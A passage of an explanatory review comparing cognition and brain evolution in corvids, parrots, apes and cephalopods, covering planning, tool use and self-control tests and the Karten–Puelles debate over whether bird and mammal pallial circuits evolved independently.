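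A simplified calculation with Lind's settings shows how well such a learner would do. The learning rate α is 0.2, the food is worth 6, and every action starts with a value of 1. The ravens had 35 training trials with the cap and at least 8 with the stone. If all of those trials succeeded, and ignoring the small penalty Lind gives each action, the value of taking the cap rises to about 6.0 and the value of taking the stone to about 3.1. Lind assumes five unrewarded encounters with the useless objects, which lower their value to about 0.3. In the first test, the learner would then pick the cap 99% of the time and the stone about 85% of the time. Without *w*, it would do no better than chance. The cap's value also exceeds the 2 that Lind assigns to the small piece of food, so the learner passes up the food without any separate ability for self-control.

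Lind's full simulations of 500 animals matched the ravens closely when they traded caps but underestimated their success with the stone. The simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, as in the real experiments, because the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The simulations show that the difference between the two species' scores could have come from the training, though they don't prove that real ravens or apes learned this way.

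Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out simple conditioning with a further experiment, in which an ape that came back with the right tool received food without having to use it. Two apes brought the right tool on only 2 of 16 occasions, which suggests that carrying the tool was not simply a rewarded habit. The simulation fits this result worst. Lind replies that the link between tool and food was less clear in this experiment and that two of the four apes never attempted the problem, so the low score is hard to interpret.

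Lind also points out that behaviour explained by associative learning is not necessarily simple, since similar learning rules helped computer programs beat human champions at chess and Go. The comparison is limited, though, because those programs also search ahead through possible moves, while Lind's simulated animal cannot imagine any outcome.

The best answer to the objection is an experiment in which past reward does not identify the right tool. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. More than one of the tools had earned food before, but only one fitted the apparatus the crow had just seen. The crows chose that tool over the other tools and a less attractive piece of food. Having learned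 which tools earn food can't explain this choice on its own. A crow might still have learned a rule such as "after seeing this box, take that stick", which requires remembering the box for five minutes but not imagining the future.

### Solving problems in several steps

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, so researchers have often tested them on problems that need several tools in turn. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, 2009) gave seven captive crows six tasks that needed up to three tools. In the hardest task, a crow had to use one tool to reach a second, the second to reach a third, and the third to reach the food. Five crows used tools in sequence, four of them on their first trial. Practice on the separate steps helped but was not essential, and the successful birds were not just probing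 at random. Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of human-like planning or reasoning by analogy, because a crow could complete the sequence by taking one sensible step at a time.

Romana Gruber and colleagues made that harder in 2019 by hiding each stage of the problem from the others. After picking up one tool, a crow could no longer see the food or the next tool and had to remember where each was. Some hidden boxes held useless tools, and others held a useful tool that the crow couldn't reach or use for its purpose. The crows kept the hidden objects and their locations in mind as they worked through the steps. An animal that responded only to what it could see would have struggled, so this is better evidence of planning than Wimpenny's tasks provide. It is uncertain whether the crows worked out the whole sequence before starting.

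Parrots can also solve problems with many steps. In 2013, Alice Auersperg and colleagues gave Goffin's cockatoos a box held shut by five different locks, each of which blocked the next. One bird opened all five without help in under two hours, and several others succeeded after seeing it done or practising the locks one by one. When the researchers removed or rearranged locks, the birds tended to skip those that no longer needed opening. Cockatoos have no known specialisation for opening locks, so their success is clearer evidence of flexible cognition than tool use by a species that depends on tools.

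### Resisting an impulse

The largest comparison of species covers a much simpler ability, holding back an obvious response. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested it in 567 animals from 36 species, using two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, watches the experimenter move it to another, and fails if it goes back to the first.

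MacLean and colleagues found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of success, and that great apes scored highest. But only seven of the species were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus, *Corvus*. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, with ten trials for each bird. The ravens made no mistakes. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, later tested 33 great tits, songbirds that weigh about 18 grams.

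| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Great tit, used to a transparent cylinder | 80% | 0.4 |
| Great tit, not used to one | 61% | 0.4 |
| Zebra finch | 52% | 0.4 |
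| Song sparrow | 27% | 1.1 |

The crows' scores show that an animal can pass this test without a large brain. The test also seems to measure more than self-control. Great tits that had spent a few days with a clear cylinder in their cage scored 19 points higher than the others. A flat transparent wall did not help, so the birds apparently had to learn about clear tubes in particular. Kabadayi's crows had been familiar with transparent objects since they were young. MacLean and colleagues did not report how much experience their animals had with such objects, but four of their bird species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning what the tube was.

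Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, tested 38 parrots from the same four species that had failed the primate battery. The parrots averaged only 45% on the tube test, although their brains are at least as large as crows'. Some touched the tube away from the food, as if exploring it. Counting only touches aimed at the food as failures raised the great green macaws' score from 59% to 77% but left the African greys at about 35%. Species differences in how parrots explore with their beaks therefore explain only part of their failure.

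### Why a perfect score can mislead

Ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100% on the cylinder task, which tests self-control. One species could still have more self-control than the other, because a test can't rank animals that all get full marks. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

A simple model of test scores shows how large a difference in ability an easy task can hide. Suppose an animal passes a trial with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), where *a* is its ability and *d* is the difficulty of the task. On an easy task with *d* = 0, an animal with ability 4 passes 98% of trials and one with ability 8 passes more than 99.9%, so over ten trials they would usually get the same score. On a harder task with *d* = 6, the first animal passes 12% of trials and the second 88%.

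Small samples make the problem worse. Five ravens had ten trials each and got all 50 right. Even if the trials were independent, which repeated trials with the same bird are not, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Animals can also reach the top score on a measure without being unusually capable. In *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)*, researchers hid food in one of several tubes and recorded whether a raven looked inside before choosing. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus macaques look less often when they have seen where the food went, which many researchers take as a sign that they are aware of what they know. The ravens looked on nearly every trial, but they looked only once, into the right tube, when they had seen the food go in, and several times when they hadn't. Recording only whether a bird looked would have missed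 this difference.

At the other end of the scale, a species that scores at chance may still have the ability being tested, as the parrots' results on the primate battery suggest. Researchers can avoid both problems by making a task harder in small steps until each species fails. They can also compare the animals' mistakes, because two species that reach the same score with different mistakes probably solve the problem differently.

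### Waiting for something better

Experimenters can make a delay-of-gratification test steadily harder by lengthening the wait until the animal gives up. Ravens, carrion crows and Goffin's cockatoos can turn down a small reward for a better one later, though only for a few minutes. *Waiting for a better possibility* reports that chimpanzees that wait longer also tend to do better on other cognitive tests, as do people who wait longer. If the same is true of birds, their waiting times would give some indication of their general abilities.

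*Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* describes several versions of the self-control test and questions whether researchers can yet use them to compare species. In one, food piles up within reach until the animal eats it. In another, the animal has to hold a piece of food and hand it back for a better one. Holding food in a beak for five minutes may be harder than leaving it on a table, so two species can differ in how long they wait because they took different versions.

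The results for parrots show that one kind of self-control is a poor predictor of another. According to *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African greys waited for better food more successfully than great green and blue-throated macaws did, but scored well below them on the cylinder task.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reached a similar conclusion from published data on many species. In their analysis of five tasks taken by seven primate species, A-not-B and waiting for a larger reward formed one group, while tasks such as reaching around a barrier formed another. They think the barrier tasks measure understanding of physical causes more than self-control. They also re-examined MacLean's data, in which the cylinder task did not clearly separate the major groups of animals, but only monkeys and apes beat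 chance on A-not-B. From this they argue that, among the species tested, only monkeys and apes have the more demanding kind of self-control, which involves weighing a present reward against an imagined future one.

For birds, the evidence behind that claim is weak. MacLean and colleagues gave each animal only one A-not-B trial, and the few birds that took it included no ravens or crows. Kabadayi and colleagues cite a study in which New Caledonian crows did much better on the task after training to follow human hands, so some failures may come from not watching the experimenter. Dunbar and Shultz treat waiting for a better reward as a sign of the demanding kind of self-control in primates, but class it as a skill for finding food in cuttlefish. Beran's more basic objection, in *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015), is that MacLean's two tasks only test whether an animal can stop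 a movement and so reveal little about how self-control evolved.

### Crows and parrots against pigeons

Reviews that combine many experiments tend to favour the birds. In *Cognition without Cortex* (2016), Onur Güntürkün and Thomas Bugnyar concluded that corvids and parrots matched apes on delay of gratification, planning, reasoning, mirror self-recognition, knowledge of one's own knowledge and understanding of others. Megan Lambert and colleagues compared corvids with parrots in 2019 and found similar abilities in many areas, but few experiments that had tested both groups in the same way. Both reviews are limited by the weaknesses of the experiments they cover. Even if some bird has passed a test for each ability, that does not show that any one species has them all. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues that a single ranking with humans at the top is misleading, because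 skills that go together in humans need not go together in other animals.

Tests on pigeons help separate abilities common to birds from those special to corvids and parrots. Pigeons can learn many of the same tasks but usually need more training and transfer less of what they learn. In 1985, Bundy Wilson, Nicholas Mackintosh and Robert Boakes taught pigeons and several corvids to choose the stimulus that matched a sample. The corvids applied the rule to new stimuli, while the pigeons seemed to have learned the particular examples.

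Anthony Wright and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in 2017. They trained animals to judge whether two pictures were the same or different, starting with a small set, and then tested them on new pictures. Magpies and Clark's nutcrackers, both corvids, did better on the new pictures than pigeons, rhesus monkeys or capuchins that had trained on the same small set. The pigeons and monkeys also learned the general rule, but they needed more training pictures than the corvids did.

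Pigeons can also do surprisingly well with the right training. Damian Scarf and colleagues reported in 2011 that pigeons trained to order groups of one, two and three objects by number could then order groups of up to nine, about as well as monkeys on the same kind of test. In the 1980s, Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box toward a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When they hung the banana out of reach, pigeons with both skills pushed the box under it and climbed up, much as chimpanzees had done in a famous experiment. An observer who knew nothing of the training might have credited the pigeons with sudden insight. Experiments on any animal, including ravens and apes, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the animal's history.

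### Cuttlefish and octopuses

There is much less evidence on cephalopods. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that detailed biological information exists for about 60 of the roughly 800 living species, and behavioural experiments cover fewer still. A handful of laboratories have done most of the research on learning, and the animals are difficult to keep and usually live only a year or two.

The closest parallel to the work on apes is a test of waiting in common cuttlefish that Alexandra Schnell and colleagues published in 2021. Six cuttlefish learned that symbols on transparent doors showed whether a door would open at once or after a delay. They could take a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred, but taking the prawn meant losing the shrimp. All six waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They did not wait when a third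 symbol showed that the shrimp's door would stay shut. Those that waited longer also learned faster in a separate task, though six animals are too few to say much about that link.

The cuttlefish's waiting times overlap with those of some birds and monkeys, but the experiments used different food and procedures, so direct comparison is unreliable. Lind's objection also applies here, because the cuttlefish had learned what each symbol led to, and the learned value of a symbol might be enough to make them wait.

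Pauline Billard, Nicola Clayton and Christelle Jozet-Alves trained cuttlefish to signal whether they were seeing or smelling something, and reported in 2020 that the animals could later indicate which sense had told them about an earlier item. Psychologists call this source memory, and people use it to recall whether they read a piece of news or heard it from a friend. The experiment shows that cuttlefish retain this information, but not whether they relive the event. Pendleton and Clayton regard the work on corvids and cephalopods as evidence that elements of memory and foresight probably evolved convergently, although they leave the evolutionary routes open.

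The best-known claim about octopuses is that they learn by watching one another. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained common octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball, with food for the right choice and a mild electric shock for the wrong one. Untrained octopuses then watched a trained one make its choice four times. When they were given the two balls, they mostly attacked the colour it had chosen, and they did so again five days later. They learned in fewer trials than the octopuses they had watched.

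This was unexpected in a largely solitary animal, and other researchers soon criticised the experiment. Seeing another octopus attack a red ball may simply have drawn the observers' attention to red balls, without teaching them what it was doing or why. Independent replications are scarce. In a related experiment in 2000, Jean Boal and colleagues found that cuttlefish got better at catching crabs with practice, but that watching others did not account for the improvement. The octopus result is therefore much less secure than the best work on corvids.

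There is stronger evidence that octopuses can solve physical problems on their own. In a 2016 study, Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba trained seven common octopuses to open an L-shaped container of food, then tested whether they could get it through a tight hole in a partition. This required combining pulling with pushing or letting go. All seven learned to do it, and they succeeded again after the researchers turned the container around or made the partition opaque, though each change slowed them briefly. The results show flexible cognition, but they cannot be used to compare octopuses with apes, because every octopus passed every stage and an ape would approach the hole with two hands instead of eight arms.

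Evidence of octopus tool use comes from the wild. In 2009, Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman described veined octopuses in Indonesia that carried coconut shell halves under their bodies across the sea floor and later sheltered inside them. Carrying a shell makes an octopus slower and more exposed, and the benefit comes only later, so the behaviour resembles planning. But veined octopuses might inherit the tendency to carry shelter, as hermit crabs do. Field observations can't distinguish foresight from an inherited tendency, and researchers have yet to give octopuses a controlled choice like the one Boeckle and colleagues gave the crows.

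## How independent were the separate origins?

Crows and apes pass many of the same tests. The more likely it is that they evolved a shared skill separately, the more strongly that skill suggests that few brain designs work. In the worked example, a match was 4.5 times as probable if few designs work as if many do, but a 50% chance that the match was inherited from a common ancestor cut that ratio to about 1.6. The chance of inheritance also differs between parts of the brain. Birds and mammals may have evolved their circuits separately while using types of neuron inherited from their common ancestor, so researchers have to judge independence part by part.

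### Karten's circuits and Puelles's embryos

In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began tracing connections in the brains of pigeons, and later of owls and chickens. He found circuits in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) that resembled those of the mammalian neocortex. In both, receiving neurons take in sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and pass them to integrating neurons, which drive output neurons that reach other parts of the brain. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. His view dominated the field for decades, according to Quanta Magazine.

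Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, later compared embryos instead of adults and reached the opposite conclusion. Certain genes divide the embryo's pallium into regions, and Puelles counts four: medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral. The neocortex grows from the dorsal region, but most of the DVR grows from the ventral region. In mammals, the ventral region mainly produces part of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and areas that process smell. If Puelles is right, the DVR cannot be an inherited version of the neocortex, and its circuits must have evolved separately. In birds, only the hyperpallium, a smaller structure near the top of the brain, grows from the dorsal region.

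The two men were using different criteria for homology. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose call Puelles's criterion the field model, because it matches structures that grow from the same field of the embryo. The rival model matches neurons and circuits by their adult features. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), the bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, belongs with the amygdala under the field model but could count as cortex under the other. The embryo's map is also disputed. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-running disagreement about how many regions the pallium has and how they correspond between species.

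Evidence from gene activity at first seemed to support Karten's hypothesis. Suzuki and Hirata had found that the chicken pallium contains neurons with the same active genes as particular layers of the neocortex, and in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (2014) they looked for such neurons in a turtle. But a gene can be active in two neurons because they descend from the same ancestral cell type or because they do the same job, and a handful of marker genes is not enough to tell which. Researchers needed to follow cells through development and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each.

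### The same circuit in a different order

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 did this in different ways. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied when and where each part of the circuit forms. They injected embryos with EdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. A cell that stops dividing soon afterwards and becomes a neuron keeps the label, so the researchers could later see where neurons of a known age had ended up. They labelled chicks on the fourth, sixth and eighth days of development and geckos at three comparable stages. The order in which the neurons form in mice was already known.

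In the mouse neocortex, output neurons in the deep layers form first, then receiving neurons, then the integrating neurons of the upper layers. In the chick's DVR, the first neurons to form become receiving neurons. The last ones settle near the middle of the brain and, at the level of the main visual area, are not part of the sensory circuit. In the hyperpallium, most neurons form in the middle and late stages and spread across all three parts of the circuit, so a neuron's age does not predict its job. The gecko's DVR forms in the same order as the chick's, but its dorsal cortex, a thin sheet on top of the brain, probably begins with output neurons, as the mouse neocortex does.

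The progenitor cells, which divide to produce neurons, also differ. A single progenitor in a mammal can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, whereas the DVR circuit needs at least two progenitors in different places. Mice also have many progenitors of a second kind, which increase the number of neurons partway through development, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent in the chick at the stages they examined.

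The conclusion that the circuits evolved separately rests on the assumption that an inherited circuit should keep its inherited way of developing. The same labelling technique had given some support for this by showing that the circuit of the cerebellum, which birds, reptiles and mammals did inherit, forms in nearly the same order across the species tested. But the cerebellum shows only that an inherited circuit can keep its order for 300 million years, not that it must. Development sometimes changes while the finished structure stays the same. Two species of nematode worm, for instance, make the same egg-laying opening from the same cells using different chemical signals.

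The gecko result makes the assumption harder to defend. The gecko's dorsal cortex and the chick's hyperpallium both grow from the dorsal region, and many anatomists think the two descend from one structure in the ancestor of reptiles and birds. If so, the order in which that structure develops changed in at least one of the two lineages, and a changed order is not enough to establish a separate origin. The gecko data also come from only eight embryos and were not tested statistically. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot definitively rule out homology. They still think separate origins are more likely, partly because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, whose line split off before the common ancestor of birds and mammals lived. Later work did not support an early report of one in fish.

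They also built a mathematical model to explain why separate lineages would arrive at the same circuit. They represented each brain as a randomly connected network and added neurons to its regions at the rates they had measured. Both networks developed similar spontaneous activity. Spectral energy, a measure of the network's structure, was generally highest with each animal's real timetables and lower when the researchers swapped them between regions. This is weak support for a shared optimum, because three timetables can be assigned to three regions in only six ways, so the real arrangement would rank highest by chance one time in six. It is also unclear why high spectral energy would help a chick or a mouse.

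### Which neurons did both lineages inherit?

The evidence from cell types is stronger. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues measured which genes were active in each of about 3,000 early-forming neurons from the chick and a similar number from the mouse, then pooled the cells and grouped them by similarity in gene activity. Inhibitory neurons, which quiet the neurons they contact, fell into four groups, each a mixture of both species. Excitatory neurons, which stimulate the neurons they contact, fell into six groups, and in four of those more than 85% of the cells came from one species.

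Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) mapped the cell types of the whole adult chicken pallium in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, the preprint of another of the *Science* papers. They compared 91,829 adult cells with cells from mice, lizards and turtles, and added 142,429 cells from eight stages of the embryo. Nearly all the inhibitory types had a clear match in the mouse, although their proportions and locations differ. One family of inhibitory neurons that is common in the mammalian pallium makes up only about 6% of the chicken's. Another type, found in a small part of the amygdala in mice, is spread throughout the chicken's pallium.

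Some types of excitatory neuron have also survived from the common ancestor. Zaremba and colleagues found matches for parts of the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory and navigation, and for the claustrum, a thin sheet beneath the mammalian cortex. Neurons in the mesopallium, an upper part of the DVR, resembled those in the deepest layers of the neocortex, a match that appears in all three papers. Most of the other excitatory neurons in the DVR and hyperpallium, including the most common types, had only weak counterparts in the mouse. The exceptions include the DVR's receiving neurons, which closely resembled cells in the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and a sparse type in the hyperpallium, which resembled neurons in the subiculum, the hippocampus's main output area.

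The atlas also shows how a false impression of homology could arise. The nidopallium, the largest part of the DVR, and the hyperpallium grow from different regions of the embryo, and earlier experiments had shown that neurons do not migrate between them. Yet many neurons in the two areas are nearly indistinguishable in the adult chicken. When Zaremba and colleagues compared cells of the same type from the two areas, they found no stretch of DNA that was significantly more accessible in one than in the other. Two days before hatching, however, the two areas still consisted mostly of different kinds of cells. The neurons must therefore become similar late in development, perhaps because they take on similar functions.

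Others had noticed this likeness before and taken it as a sign of common origin. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reports that critics thought the gene list behind this interpretation gave too much weight to genes such as those for 21 glutamate receptors, which may reveal little about how the regions formed. They suggested that the two areas had switched on the same programme independently. The atlas supports the critics and also weakens Karten's argument. If neurons from different origins can become nearly identical within one chicken, a partial likeness between chicken and mouse neurons is not enough to establish a common origin.

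A 2021 study of songbirds by Bradley Colquitt and colleagues had supported the same conclusion. They examined two clusters of DVR neurons that birds use for singing. Judged by genes for transcription factors, the proteins that control other genes and help fix a cell's identity, the excitatory neurons resembled those from the mammal's ventral pallium, as Puelles would have predicted. But judged by genes more directly involved in a neuron's work, the same cells resembled neurons of the neocortex, as Karten would have predicted. A simple interpretation is that these cells kept an inherited identity while their function converged on that of cortical neurons.

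### Inherited switches

Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared enhancers, the short stretches of DNA where transcription factors attach to control genes. An enhancer's sequence can change a great deal over 300 million years, but its combination of attachment sites may stay recognisable.

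To find those combinations, Hecker and colleagues trained deep-learning models to predict which type of brain cell a stretch of accessible DNA came from. They trained two models on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data. Then they gave the mouse and human models the 100 most distinctive stretches from each type of chicken cell. Although these models had not been trained on chicken DNA, they identified the brain's supporting cells almost one for one and sorted neurons correctly into broad classes. To check what the models had learned, the researchers altered one enhancer letter by letter in mouse immune cells. The changes that reduced its activity fell mainly at the sites the models had marked as important.

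Supporting cells and inhibitory neurons had highly similar codes in birds and mammals. Excitatory neurons had diverged most, but some similarities remained. Mesopallial neurons had codes closest to those of the neocortex's deep layers, while neurons in the nidopallium and hyperpallium had codes closest to those of its upper layers. If birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately using these inherited switches, this is a case of deep homology.

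The papers disagree about the DVR's receiving neurons. Hecker and colleagues matched them by overall gene activity to the fourth layer of the neocortex, where signals from the thalamus arrive and where Karten's theory would place them. Zaremba and colleagues matched them to the piriform cortex, which fits Puelles's theory because the piriform cortex grows from the ventral region. The two comparisons used some of the same software, and until someone explains why their results differ, this part of the circuit is not firm evidence for either theory.

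Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine drew different conclusions from the same results. Maria Tosches said Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better, though they would partly please Puelles. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the study of developing circuits, said both were right. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. García-Moreno's team calls two neurons convergent if they have similar gene activity but grow from different parts of the embryo, while others would call them homologous.

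Marco Grillo, another member of that team, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison fits the evidence well, because birds and mammals inherited a pallium, its inhibitory neurons and some of its gene switches, then probably evolved their sensory circuits separately, just as birds and bats inherited a forelimb and evolved wings separately. The main gap in the evidence is that all three papers studied chickens. No comparable atlas exists for a crow or a parrot, and none of the three papers focused on the NCL, which much of a bird's flexible cognition depends on.

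### What an octopus shares with a vertebrate

There is no such dispute about the octopus's large-scale wiring. Its brain has no pallium or thalamus and forms from the paired nerve cords of a mollusc embryo. Most of what it shares with a vertebrate brain evolved before brains did. Neurons in both release glutamate, acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Many of the proteins at those junctions are even older, since sponges, which have no neurons, carry genes for them.

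Octopus and vertebrate eyes both detect light with opsins, a family of proteins that was already diverse in the animals' last common ancestor. The octopus's main light-sensitive cells use one branch of the family, and the rods and cones of vertebrates use another. Vertebrates also kept the first branch, in a small number of retinal neurons that help set the body clock.

Cephalopods and vertebrates also share some of the genes that lay out the embryo's brain. Shigeno and colleagues report that the eye gene *Pax-6* is active in the eyes and the front of the brain in squid embryos, much as in vertebrates. Other inherited genes mark out divisions further back, including a boundary like the one between the vertebrate midbrain and hindbrain. But the researchers call the evidence mixed, because the *Hox* genes, which mark positions from head to tail in most animals, do not follow their usual nested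 order in the arms and funnel.

Some biologists believe that the common ancestor passed on more than this. Ragworms and insects have paired learning centres called mushroom bodies, and in ragworms the combination of genes active as these develop resembles that of the vertebrate pallium. Mushroom bodies and the pallium might both descend from a single small centre in the ancestor, which many lineages later lost. Shigeno and colleagues present this as an alternative to their own count of more than five separate origins of centralised nervous systems. If this alternative is correct, the octopus's higher lobes may have evolved from the same centre. But that centre was probably tiny, and it would explain little of the wiring in a brain with tens of millions of neurons.

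The octopus genome also shows convergence that began with inherited genes. In 2015 Caroline Albertin and colleagues sequenced the California two-spot octopus and found that its basic set of neuronal genes was much like that of other invertebrates. But two gene families had grown enormously, which biologists had thought happened only in vertebrates. One family encodes protocadherins, proteins on the surface of neurons that help to organise connections. Octopuses and vertebrates inherited a few of these genes and multiplied them separately. That suggests large nervous systems need many different protocadherins, although both lineages could only multiply genes they already had. The octopus also has genes found in no other group, some of them active in its brain, and it edits the RNA copies of its genes far more than most animals do.

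How independent the octopus's case is therefore depends on which feature one compares. If its wiring turned out to match a vertebrate's, the match would probably not be inherited, so it would be strong evidence that few arrangements work. Finding that its synapses change with experience by the same rule as a vertebrate's would be much weaker evidence, because the common ancestor probably had synapses that could already change.

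In 1972 the zoologist Andrew Packard argued that competition with fish drove the ancestors of squid and octopuses to become faster, sharper-sighted and more like fish. If he was right, vertebrates helped cause the octopus's intelligence, even though they contributed nothing to its design. This doesn't affect comparisons between the designs, but it matters for estimating how often intelligence would evolve on a planet without fish.

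### Counting the origins

The number of separate origins depends on how much shared inheritance one ignores when counting them. The loosest rule counts every group that shows flexible cognition but whose close relatives mostly do not.

| Rule | Groups counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The group shows more flexible cognition than most of its relatives | Crows, parrots, apes, toothed whales, elephants, octopuses, cuttlefish | 7 |
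| The group also built its higher brain circuits separately | Mammals, birds, cephalopods | 3 |
| The group also inherited no higher brain region in common with the others | Vertebrates, cephalopods | 2 |

The figure of seven is approximate. Counting capuchin monkeys separately from apes would raise it, and discounting the evidence on elephants would lower it. The figure also overstates how much independent evidence there is about brain design, because apes, whales and elephants all inherited a neocortex from an early mammal and separately evolved mainly its enlargement. Octopuses and cuttlefish likewise inherited their brain plan from a shared ancestor that probably lived more than 200 million years ago.

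Crows and parrots are even more closely related, because parrots are the nearest living relatives of the order that includes crows and other songbirds. Güntürkün and colleagues note that crocodiles have a tiny NCL with the same dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that signals reward among other things. The common ancestor of birds and crocodiles, which lived some 250 million years ago, therefore probably had an NCL too, long before crows and parrots split. Crows and parrots each enlarged an inherited structure, so their NCLs count as one origin.

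Güntürkün and colleagues conclude from the NCL's position in the DVR that it and the prefrontal cortex evolved separately. This inference depends on Puelles's criterion being correct, but by their own account, the songbird study shows that a neuron's place in the embryo does not fix what it becomes. The chicken atlas is better evidence for their conclusion, because the most common excitatory neurons of the nidopallium, where the NCL lies, resemble mouse neurons only faintly. Three is therefore a better estimate than two for the number of origins of complex pallial or pallium-like circuits, though it could fall if a future atlas found closer matches in the NCL itself.

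The worked example roughly shows how much evidence each kind of comparison provides. Suppose that the chance of inheriting some feature of wiring is 90% for crows and parrots, 50% for birds and mammals, and 10% for vertebrates and octopuses. These percentages are guesses, but their order follows the evidence. A match then favours the hypothesis that few designs work, by a ratio of about 1.1 for crows and parrots, 1.6 for birds and mammals, and 3.3 for vertebrates and octopuses. It would take about six matches as weak as the one between crows and parrots to provide as much evidence as one between a bird and a mammal, and about sixteen to provide as much as one between a vertebrate and an octopus.

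The synapse had a single origin among the animals in the table, since they all inherited it. The only likely candidates for a second origin are comb jellies, transparent marine animals whose neurons are so unusual that some biologists think they evolved separately, but nobody has shown that a comb jelly can solve a new problem.

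## How similar are the circuits of bird and mammal brains?

Bird and mammal brains are wired most alike in the areas that process the senses. The NCL in birds has no layers, yet its neurons behave much like those in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. Many of these similarities probably evolved independently. However, both lineages inherited a hippocampus from their common ancestor, so similarities there are weaker evidence that only a few brain designs work.

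### Layers and columns

The neurons of the neocortex form columns as well as layers. Each column runs through all the layers, and its neurons mostly respond to the same small part of the input, such as one patch of skin. In the circuit that Karten compared with the bird's, the fourth layer receives signals from the thalamus, the layers above it send signals to other areas of the neocortex, and the deep layers send output to the rest of the brain. Neuroscientists call this the canonical circuit because it repeats, with small variations, across the whole neocortex.

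In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) looked for something similar in birds. They passed polarised light through brain slices from three pigeons to see which way the nerve fibres ran, and compared the slices with others from a rat, a monkey and a human. They then used tracers, chemicals that travel along fibres and show where they lead, in 39 more pigeons and nine barn owls.

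In the birds' sensory areas, as in the neocortex, most fibres ran in two directions at right angles. In the visual part of the DVR, signals from the thalamus arrive in a band of neurons called the entopallium. These neurons send parallel bundles of fibres, each 15 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre wide, up to the mesopallium, which sends fibres back to the same place. Neurons in a band between the two send fibres sideways to the NCL and to areas that control movement. Stacho and colleagues found the same arrangement in the DVR's areas for hearing and for touch on the face, and a related one in the hyperpallium. The circuits differed only slightly between pigeons and owls, which are distant relatives. In owls, the hyperpallium's input band is thicker and has two parts, which probably helps them judge depth with their forward-facing eyes.

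The pattern stops where the sensory areas end. In the rear of the nidopallium, which contains the NCL, the fibres form a patchwork in which each patch has its own directions. Areas for association, which combine information from several senses, and areas for movement are clustered in this way in birds, whereas in mammals they are part of the same layered sheet as the senses. The sensory circuits also differ from the mammalian one:

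| | Mammalian neocortex | Bird hyperpallium | Bird sensory DVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the input layer from the rest of the circuit | Modest | Extensive | Extensive |
| Output to lower parts of the brain | Direct, from the deep layers | Direct, from the uppermost band | Indirect, through a separate cluster called the arcopallium |

A column in a mammal's visual cortex can therefore send signals directly to the brainstem, while a column in a bird's DVR has to go through the arcopallium. The heavier feedback in the bird's circuit may matter more than this difference. A neuron in a mammal's fourth layer responds mainly to signals from the thalamus, but its counterpart in a bird also gets feedback from the neurons it has just sent signals to. Güntürkün and colleagues think this could change what the circuit computes. A wiring diagram alone can't show whether it does, and researchers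 have barely begun to record from these circuits in enough detail to find out.

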